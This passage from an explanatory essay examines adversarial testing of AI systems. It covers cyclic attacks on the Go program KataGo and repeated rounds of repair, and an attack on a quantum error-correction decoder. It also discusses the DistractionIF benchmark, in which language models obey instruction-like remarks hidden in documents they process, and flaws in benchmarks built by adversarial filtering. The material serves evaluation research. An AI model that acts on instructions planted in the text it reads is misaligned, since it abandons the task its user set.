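KataGo's developers tried that repair in December 2022, when they began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions with rings. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The repair worked against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the May 2023 network won 94.1% of its games against that attacker even without search.

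New attackers did much better. Researchers produced most of them by training an earlier attacker further against the repaired network.

| KataGo network | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
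| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

The 47% and 65% win rates come from different attackers with different amounts of training, so the rise doesn't show that KataGo became weaker. More search helped the December 2023 network. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that the same cyclic attacker won only 27% of its games at 65,536 visits. In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training data, but Tseng and colleagues still found another cyclic attacker that won most of its games at that level of search. Its ring was larger and more oblong than the original.

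In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back. But Go's "superko" rule forbids repeating an earlier board position, which here rules out the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, yet a KataGo developer reports in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that changing the superko rule in these positions makes no difference to the network's predictions. The same shape is common in real games where the rule doesn't matter, and the developer's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from them. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

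### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also automated the cycle of attack and repair. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until its win rate levelled off, with 18% of its games played against the latest attacker and the rest from self-play. They then trained the attacker against the new KataGo.

With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on, and it could usually beat earlier attackers too. By the standards of inoculation, this looks like fast recovery from a blind spot in the training data.

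The ninth version still lost to new attackers. Tseng and colleagues trained one from an early starting point, without letting it play any of the intermediate versions. It also exploited a ring, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a second new attacker, which started from the original cyclic attacker and won 91.5% of games at 512 visits.

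At 4,096 visits, however, these two attackers won only 4% and 5% of their games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the unrepaired KataGo, so the nine rounds had given considerable protection. But the attacker that had trained through all nine rounds won 42% of its games even at 65,536 visits, using 26% of the defender's compute. Testing only the two new attackers at 4,096 visits would have made the repair look successful. A repaired model's success against a new adversary means little without the adversary's training history and the amount of search on each side.

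All the attackers from the nine rounds used rings, with differences that hardly matter to a person, such as the size of the group inside. KataGo's defences against one variant did not reliably work against others. The KataGo developer explains that rings can differ in size, whether they have an eye, how many liberties each group has and many other features, which combine into an enormous number of cases. An attacker that has found one case that works gains nothing by finding others.

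Attacking also took 18 times as much compute as defending. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a way to generate the attacks with less compute.

### A different architecture with the same weakness

The Go programs known to be vulnerable to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, which process the board in small neighbourhoods and combine the results layer by layer. KataGo's developer proposed that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on groups that form large rings.

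To test this, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained it only on its own self-play games, so it could not copy the weakness from an older program. By their estimate, it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

At 65,536 visits, the transformer lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attacker retrained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of its games to the original attacker, which had never played a transformer. Even that small share is significant, because the original attacker is so weak that it should almost never beat a strong player. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where distance is very unlikely to be the problem.

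The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likeliest remaining cause, because an opponent with the same habits may never exploit a mistake that both sides share. The experiment doesn't establish this, since both networks learned by self-play. A fairer test would keep the architecture the same and train it against a varied population of opponents. Tseng and colleagues also leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better.

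*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers lowered the cyclic attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. This does not contradict the result above, because the test used 24 existing games that an attacker had played against a different network. A new architecture can resist old attacks and still have the weakness, as the transformer in that earlier result did when it beat the original attacker 97.5% of the time.

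### KataGo since 2024

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the problem unsolved because some combination of features will always be missing from the training data.

On 29 July 2026, KataGo's training site announced version 1.17.0, the first official release to support transformer models, which the site describes as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The main training run is also due to switch to them. Tseng and colleagues' experiment gives no reason to expect the change of architecture alone to remove the weakness.

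Other weaknesses in Go programs are gone or nearly gone. Wang mentions a complex opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, and ladders, which are long chases across the board. Both once troubled many programs, but after targeted countermeasures nobody can use them to beat top programs consistently. KataGo, for example, receives a map of the stones that a ladder could capture, so its network doesn't have to work this out. Both were probably easier to fix than the weakness involving rings, because the opening is one specific sequence and an ordinary program can calculate a ladder, while no comparable shortcut covers every ring.

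### A decoder whose weak spot moved

A much smaller system, a neural decoder for quantum computers, shows a similar pattern. Quantum computers make frequent errors, and they take regular measurements that give indirect signs of what went wrong. The decoder uses these measurements to infer whether an error has flipped the stored value. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to change a decoder's answer from "no error" to "error" by flipping as few measurement bits as possible.

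The attack succeeded on 91.2% of test samples and needed an average of 1.02 bit flips. Most successes came from flipping the same bit. After Ikeda retrained the decoder on the attacker's examples, the same attacker's success rate fell to 16.2%. A new attacker, trained from scratch against the retrained decoder, mostly flipped a different bit.

Ikeda reports that successful attacks through the original bit fell by 96%, from 36,610 to 1,339. This drop is hard to interpret because the two counts appear to come from different attackers, and the second may have used the original bit less because it used the new one instead. The first count also far exceeds the 9,206 test samples, although a successful attack took about one flip. Ikeda gives no overall success rate for the new attacker, so the size of the remaining weakness is unknown.

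Every adversarial example used in the repair carried the label "no error", so the decoder could have improved by giving that answer more often. Its accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%, and always answering "no error" would score 92%. Some of the attacks may not have exposed mistakes. Each input has only eight bits, so flipping one produces another of the 256 possible inputs, and "error" may be the right answer for some of these. The experiment supports little beyond the claim that the most exploitable bit changed after the repair.

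Research on images has gone through the same cycle for longer. *Position* (2025) describes how training on single-step attacks led researchers to develop multi-step attacks, which prompted another defence that others then broke.

### Twenty rounds of human-written examples

Repeated repair can also make failures harder to find. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers write hypotheses about ten paragraphs and paid a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled a large RoBERTa model and passed a check by other workers. After each of 20 rounds of 550 hypotheses, they fine-tuned the model on everything collected so far. For comparison, one group of workers faced a model that never changed, and another wrote hypotheses without a model.

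The share of hypotheses that fooled the updated model fell over the rounds. It stayed roughly constant for the unchanged model, so the decline was unlikely to be due to workers becoming tired or careless. The examples workers wrote to fool the updated model also became harder from round to round.

The researchers and other specialists wrote about 1,000 test pairs without consulting a model, to check whether the repair went beyond the workers' own examples. A model trained on all 20 rounds from the updated condition made 26% fewer errors on these pairs than one trained on the ordinary examples. After the first four rounds, however, the ordinary examples had been the better training data. Stopping there, as most earlier studies had, would have led to the conclusion that adversarial data was a poor way to improve a model.

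Two features of the experiment made success easier than in Go. Training and test used the same ten paragraphs, so 20 rounds could cover much of what people might ask about them. The adversaries were crowdworkers who wrote ten sentences at a time, while the Go attackers used hundreds of days of processor time to train against one opponent. The falling rate shows that people found it harder to fool the model, but an automated search might still have found many failures.

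### Larger models that obey the wrong text

A weakness can grow as models get larger. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a benchmark called DistractionIF. Each model gets a task, such as translating a document, and the document contains three hidden remarks that resemble instructions, like a leftover note to "Output as JSON". The model should treat such a note as part of the text to translate. It passes only if it does the task, keeps the right format and follows none of the three remarks.

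In the Qwen3 family, without step-by-step reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 65.97% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% for the one with 235 billion. The smallest model is much less capable at almost everything else. It may do better here partly because it does not recognise a passing remark as an instruction, and so does not follow it.

Su and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' probabilities. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, with higher values for less probable text. They calculated

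robustness margin = perplexity of a distracted answer / perplexity of a correct answer

The correct answers' margin over the distracted ones shrank from 2.24 in the smallest model to 1.30 in the one with 32 billion parameters, so the distracted answers became relatively more probable. This fits the view that larger models are more inclined to read stray remarks as instructions. But all the distracted answers came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the correct ones came from another developer's model, Gemini 3 Pro. Larger Qwen3 models might favour the distracted answers partly because they share a writing style with the model that wrote them.

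Targeted training reduced the weakness. Su and colleagues generated 2,000 new examples and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for meeting the criteria. In all the examples, the task and the document were in one message.

| Where the task appears | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the document | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| In a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
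| In the system prompt | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The largest gain, 15.5 points, came in an arrangement that the model had not trained on, and scores on two general tests of instruction-following rose slightly. But the same procedure generated the training and test examples, and nobody searched for new kinds of distracting remark that would still mislead the repaired model. The model was also fairly small, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

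### Distractors that contain no instructions

*Lost in the Noise*, which adds irrelevant material to questions from 11 datasets, reports different results on model size. It compares two Qwen3 reasoning models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, that score almost the same without the added material (58.4 and 58.8). The published averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest scores, so the table also gives the loss calculated from ordinary averages of the same results.

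| Added material | Loss for 4B: harmonic, ordinary | Loss for 30B: harmonic, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated document | 22.6%, 21.9% | 15.2%, 14.3% |
| Unrelated chat history | 20.4%, 18.0% | 16.1%, 15.4% |
| Misleading text written for the question | 43.9%, 35.8% | 40.5%, 36.3% |

The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, handles unrelated material better. It also has a small advantage on text written to mislead, but that advantage disappears when ordinary averages are used. The choice of average matters even more for the most striking result in *Lost in the Noise*, an 80.6% loss for a model with 8 billion parameters. One score close to zero accounts for much of that figure, and the loss is about 45% with ordinary averages. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word.

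DistractionIF tests whether a model refrains from acting on an instruction, so a better grasp of instructions can make failure more likely. *Lost in the Noise* instead tests whether a model can still solve a problem amid useless information, which a better grasp of the problem should help it to recognise. The models also worked differently, since the decline with size in DistractionIF appeared without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on lowered the scores of Qwen3 models up to about 32 billion parameters, except for those that use only part of their network for each word, whose scores rose. Neither benchmark therefore supports the broad conclusion that larger models are less robust to distraction.

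More computation does not reliably fix these weaknesses either. Extra search usually protected KataGo, but in *Lost in the Noise* longer reasoning was correlated with lower accuracy. The longer reasoning may not have caused the errors, because distractors that closely resemble the question could both make a problem harder and lengthen the reasoning.

*Lost in the Noise* shows that a weakness that persists after supervised fine-tuning can shrink under a different training method. The researchers trained models in several ways on the same collection of examples with distractors. Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had an average score of 24.6 under misleading text. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised it to 31.5, and an added reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. If the researchers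 had tried only supervised fine-tuning, the weakness would have looked like one that the model could not overcome.

### Old weaknesses in later models

Newer models improve more on some weaknesses than on others. Before any training on HANS, RoBERTa-large was about 15 points more accurate than BERT on subsequence pairs, averaged across both labels, but hardly any better on constituent pairs. On the stress tests, it made large gains on antonyms but not on negation.

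These models date from 2018 and 2019, so their scores don't show what models in 2026 can do. A high score from a current model wouldn't be enough to show that the weakness is gone, because HANS has been public since 2019 and the model may have seen its templates in training. Training on examples from those templates was enough for BERT to score 100%. A researcher would have to write new sentences with the same traps, or have a new adversary search for them.

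## When the adversarial test itself is at fault

The rules of Go determine who won, so wrong labels can't explain KataGo's losses. Most adversarial tests, however, depend on labels that people wrote and on someone's choice of which items to keep, and either can cause failures unrelated to the ability being tested. When that happens, the inference from recovery to diagnosis fails because its first premise, that the test is sound, is false.

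### Construct validity

A construct is a quantity that nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or skill at handling negation. Construct validity is how well a test's scores support claims about the construct it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, and Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. A test has content validity if its items cover every important part of the construct. It has convergent validity if its scores agree with those of other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity if they agree less well with tests of other constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of MATH and FrontierMath, whose scores should rise and fall together if both measure mathematical reasoning.

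The negation stress test has poor content validity, because every item adds the same phrase, "and false is not true". Its discriminant validity is also doubtful, because the word-overlap test adds a very similar phrase without "not". A model that makes errors when any phrase is added would do badly on both tests.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate. Bean and colleagues recommend checking whether failures correlate with an unrelated demand, such as a strict output format.

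### Testing a model on its own failures

Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 items, and 50 of those failures are the same. Both have 90% accuracy. If a researcher keeps only the items that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the researcher keeps B's failures instead, the scores are reversed. In general,

B's score on A's failures = 1 − (failures they share / A's failures)

This formula leaves out B's other mistakes. A third model that fails 200 of the 1,000 items, including only 20 of the items A failed, would score 80% and easily beat B, despite making twice as many mistakes overall.

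The same effect can look like recovery. Suppose fine-tuning only changes which items A gets wrong, giving it B's pattern of mistakes. Its accuracy on the original test is still 90%, but its score on its old failures rises from 0% to 50%. The share of the gap closed, R, is then 50/90, or 56%, with no damage. This would look like partial recovery from a data blind spot, although the model is no better. Fine-tuning A on the same number of ordinary examples would show how much of the gain comes from reshuffled mistakes. Rule-based tests such as HANS avoid the problem because they keep every item.

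### Filtering with 18 different models

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the selection effect by filtering the same test data with 18 models. They fine-tuned each model on part of the training data and recorded its internal representation of every example. They then trained many simple classifiers on these representations, deleted the test items that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated these two steps until a round removed few items. Separately, they fine-tuned all 18 models on all the training data and tested them on the remaining items.

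Most models scored 80% to 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. Models dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model as they did, except for the weakest, which were already near the bottom. None rose.

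Phang and colleagues acknowledge that the unstable rankings are partly due to how close the scores are. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can change the order. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, where scores stayed well above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher. The drop in score for the model used as the filter is harder to excuse, because it is the same effect shown in the worked example.

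Human-written adversarial data gave similar results. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models trained only on ordinary data scored at chance, while RoBERTa-large, the model the writers had tried to fool, scored well below chance. Selecting examples that the model got wrong would produce a score that low, but guessing would not. This evidence is more limited because only two of the 18 models had been targets for human writers.

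Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filtering model, the less the original annotators had agreed on the items that remained after filtering. Some of these items may be hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled.

### How filtering collects label errors

Suppose a test has 10,000 items and 2% of the labels are wrong. A good model gives the correct answer to the 200 mislabelled items, so the scoring program counts all 200 as failures. The table compares two models that differ in how often they fail the 9,800 correctly labelled items.

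| | Model that errs on 5% of sound items | Model that errs on 1% of sound items |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 490 | 98 |
| False failures from wrong labels | 200 | 200 |
| Share of apparent failures that are mislabelled | 29% | 67% |
| Score on similar failures after a perfect repair | 71% | 33% |
| R after a perfect repair | 76% | 34% |

If m is the share of wrong labels and e is the model's error rate on sound items, the mislabelled share of its failures is

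m / (m + (1 − m)·e)

If 2% of the examples are mislabeled, wrong labels make up most of the failures once the model's real error rate falls below about 2%. As models improve, a larger share of the examples that filtering selects are therefore mislabeled, even if the original data stay the same.

The last two rows matter for diagnosis. Even if fine-tuning completely repaired the better model, the model would still disagree with two thirds of the labels in a challenge dataset made from such failures. R would stop at 34%, and a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model has a persistent weakness. This assumes that the wrong labels follow no pattern that the model could learn from fine-tuning.

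Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found faulty items in 15 older benchmarks on which leading models already did well. They inspected every sampled item that at least one of several models had failed. On most of the benchmarks, faulty items accounted for more than half of the models' failures. One faulty question includes the words "You had 14 bags" and then asks how many bags you have, but the official answer is 2.

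But some of the failures were real. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Researchers who dismissed all the remaining failures as label noise would have missed this systematic weakness.

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together, to find bad labels. Stronger models do better on hard but sound items but worse on mislabelled ones, because they are more likely to find the true answer. Using results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, Land and Bikel flagged items where stronger models disagreed more with the official answer. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the others.

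They also tried ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer, which is close to adversarial filtering with ten adversaries. Of the top 200, excluding items with no clear answer, 91.5% were mislabelled. These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which judged the labels by combining the opinions of several strong models. If all strong models made the same mistake, GPT-5.4 would probably count it as a label error, so the method could hide the shared weaknesses that an adversarial test is supposed to reveal.

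### An exam made of questions that models failed

Humanity's Last Exam is a prominent test built by this kind of selection. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Contributors tried their questions on leading models and could submit only those that the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, and the public exam contains 2,500. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The paper describes these low scores as "partially by design".

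A wrong official answer helps a question pass this filter, because a model that solves the question correctly will not match it. Human review was the main safeguard against such errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) prints the reviewers' instructions, which told them to check whether the answer made sense but did not require them to solve questions that would take more than five minutes. Many wrong answers could have reached review even if contributors were careful. If all 70,000 attempts had been separate questions and 4% had wrong answers, those would have made up about 2,800 of the 13,000 questions sent for review, or 22%.

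Later audits found many errors. The research company FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam to be incorrect or misleading (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The organisers' own check put the figure at 18%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had wrong or physically impossible reference answers.

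Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Some revisions were to notation or the worked solution, so these counts don't give an error rate for the answers. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. These gains may be slightly too large, because Zhai and colleagues relied partly on models' answers to make the corrections.

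### What people score on the same items

Researchers need to check that people can answer the adversarial items correctly. To make the comparison fair, they should also give people the same choices as the model, as Firestone argues in distinguishing competence from performance.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues made this check for CIFAR-10 images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Their best network classified 73.71% of images correctly after an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled it. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four were right, or if one person was right and confident, which left 727 invalid images. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network,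 because the attack had created a convincing picture of the wrong class.

| | All attacked images | Invalid images removed |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Some of the apparent weakness therefore came from the test, but a gap of about 17 points remained in both columns. The human figures are probably too high, since they assume that people would correctly label every image that the network did. The screening also favours the network, because Bartoldson and colleagues looked for invalid images only among its failures, so any that it labelled correctly stayed in the test. The comparison is uneven even with the invalid images removed, because the attack was designed to fool the network and not people. The exact figures need replication, because there were only three human raters, all from the research team.

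Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, built the human comparison into a score for the dataset itself. They used item response theory to estimate the probability that a person or model with skill β answers a question correctly:

p = σ(γ·(β − θ))

Here θ is the question's difficulty, γ is how sharply it separates skilled from unskilled test-takers, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The score for a question is

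AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin μ is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. The term δ measures disagreement among the most skilled people, and κ, which runs from 0 to 1, raises the score of questions that separate test-takers well. A dataset's score is the average over its questions and is positive if they are harder for models than for people.

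| Dataset | μ | δ | κ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA (new questions by trivia writers) | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe (older trivia questions) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step general knowledge) | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 | −0.21 |

All four datasets were meant to be adversarial, but by 2024 two of them were easier for models than for people. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. Whether a dataset is adversarial therefore depends on the models of the time.

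Whether a question is adversarial also depends on who answers it. Trivia experts and crowdworkers answered AdvQA, but only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one person replied "No idea", an answer that is weak evidence about human reasoning. The allowance for ambiguity is also weak. δ is the average deviation of a set of probabilities, so it cannot exceed 0.5. Even extreme disagreement among experts therefore reduces a question's score by at most a third. Sung and colleagues relied on editors and players to remove badly written questions from AdvQA, which left 182 of the original 399.

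### Coverage and adversarial competitions

Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that filtering also narrows a test's coverage, a problem that better labels would not solve. If the filtering model handles passive sentences well but not negation, the filtered test will have plenty of negation and hardly any passives. A new model that handles negation but fails on passives would get an excellent score. Developers could therefore climb the rankings by building models that make different mistakes from the filtering model, even if they don't make fewer.

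Researchers have a practical reason to filter anyway. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. Having ten people label each of 500,000 items would cost more than a million dollars. Removing easy items is much cheaper, but it reduces the test's coverage.

Bowman and Dahl suggest keeping a broad ordinary test and adding occasional adversarial competitions, in which people look for valid failures in each of several models. The competition measures how hard those failures are to find. If writers need 8 attempts per failure for one model and 25 for another, the second has done better against those writers. This avoids the unfairness in the worked example because each model faces its own search. The writers must still apply equal skill and effort to every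 model, and people must check that the failures are valid.

### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warns against making systems sound less capable than they are, and argues that a person could also score 0% on an adversarial test. If a test kept only the items where a careful annotator disagreed with the majority label, that annotator would score zero, even if each disagreement was reasonable. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". This is true of tests made from a model's failures, but not of rule-based tests like HANS.

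Old results can mislead in the same way. The best system in Jia and Liang's 2017 study had an F1 score of 39% under AddSent. By 2019, XLNet scored 69%, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pretrained language models, and none studied a model released after summer 2019.

Bowman worries that underclaiming makes researchers less credible. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe critics who say the system understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underclaiming could also leave society unprepared for more capable systems. Bowman therefore recommends that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar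 one.

### Rare failures that someone can look for

The best defence of adversarial testing is that some failures matter however rare they are. Suppose a system fails on one input in 100,000. A random test of 10,000 inputs would miss the failure about 90% of the time, but an attacker who finds one such input can use it again and again. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports two experiments in which adversarial searches needed 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing to find failures.

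Ordinary tests estimate expected risk, the average harm over typical inputs, whereas adversarial tests probe worst-case risk. The purpose of the test determines which risk matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) contrasts two purposes that need very different tests: defending a spam filter against someone who cannot see inside it, and measuring the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car's vision system.

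The amount of evidence needed also depends on the decision. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often it happens. But choosing between two versions of a system requires comparable measurements of both.

Bowman's criticism and this defence mostly concern different claims, so both can be right.

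| Claim | What a collection of failures found by an adversary can support |
|---|---|
| The model can fail in this way | Enough, if people confirm the correct answer |
| Someone can find such failures on purpose | Enough, for the search method and effort used |
| The model fails often in ordinary use | Not enough without a representative sample of ordinary inputs |
| One model is better than another | Not enough unless both face equally thorough searches or a test selected against neither |
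| The model lacks the ability | Not enough without a valid test and evidence against the other explanations |

A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a good score against a fixed adversary matters only to the extent that the adversary would have found any failures that existed. In its experiments, some defences that looked strong did much worse against attacks designed specifically for them.
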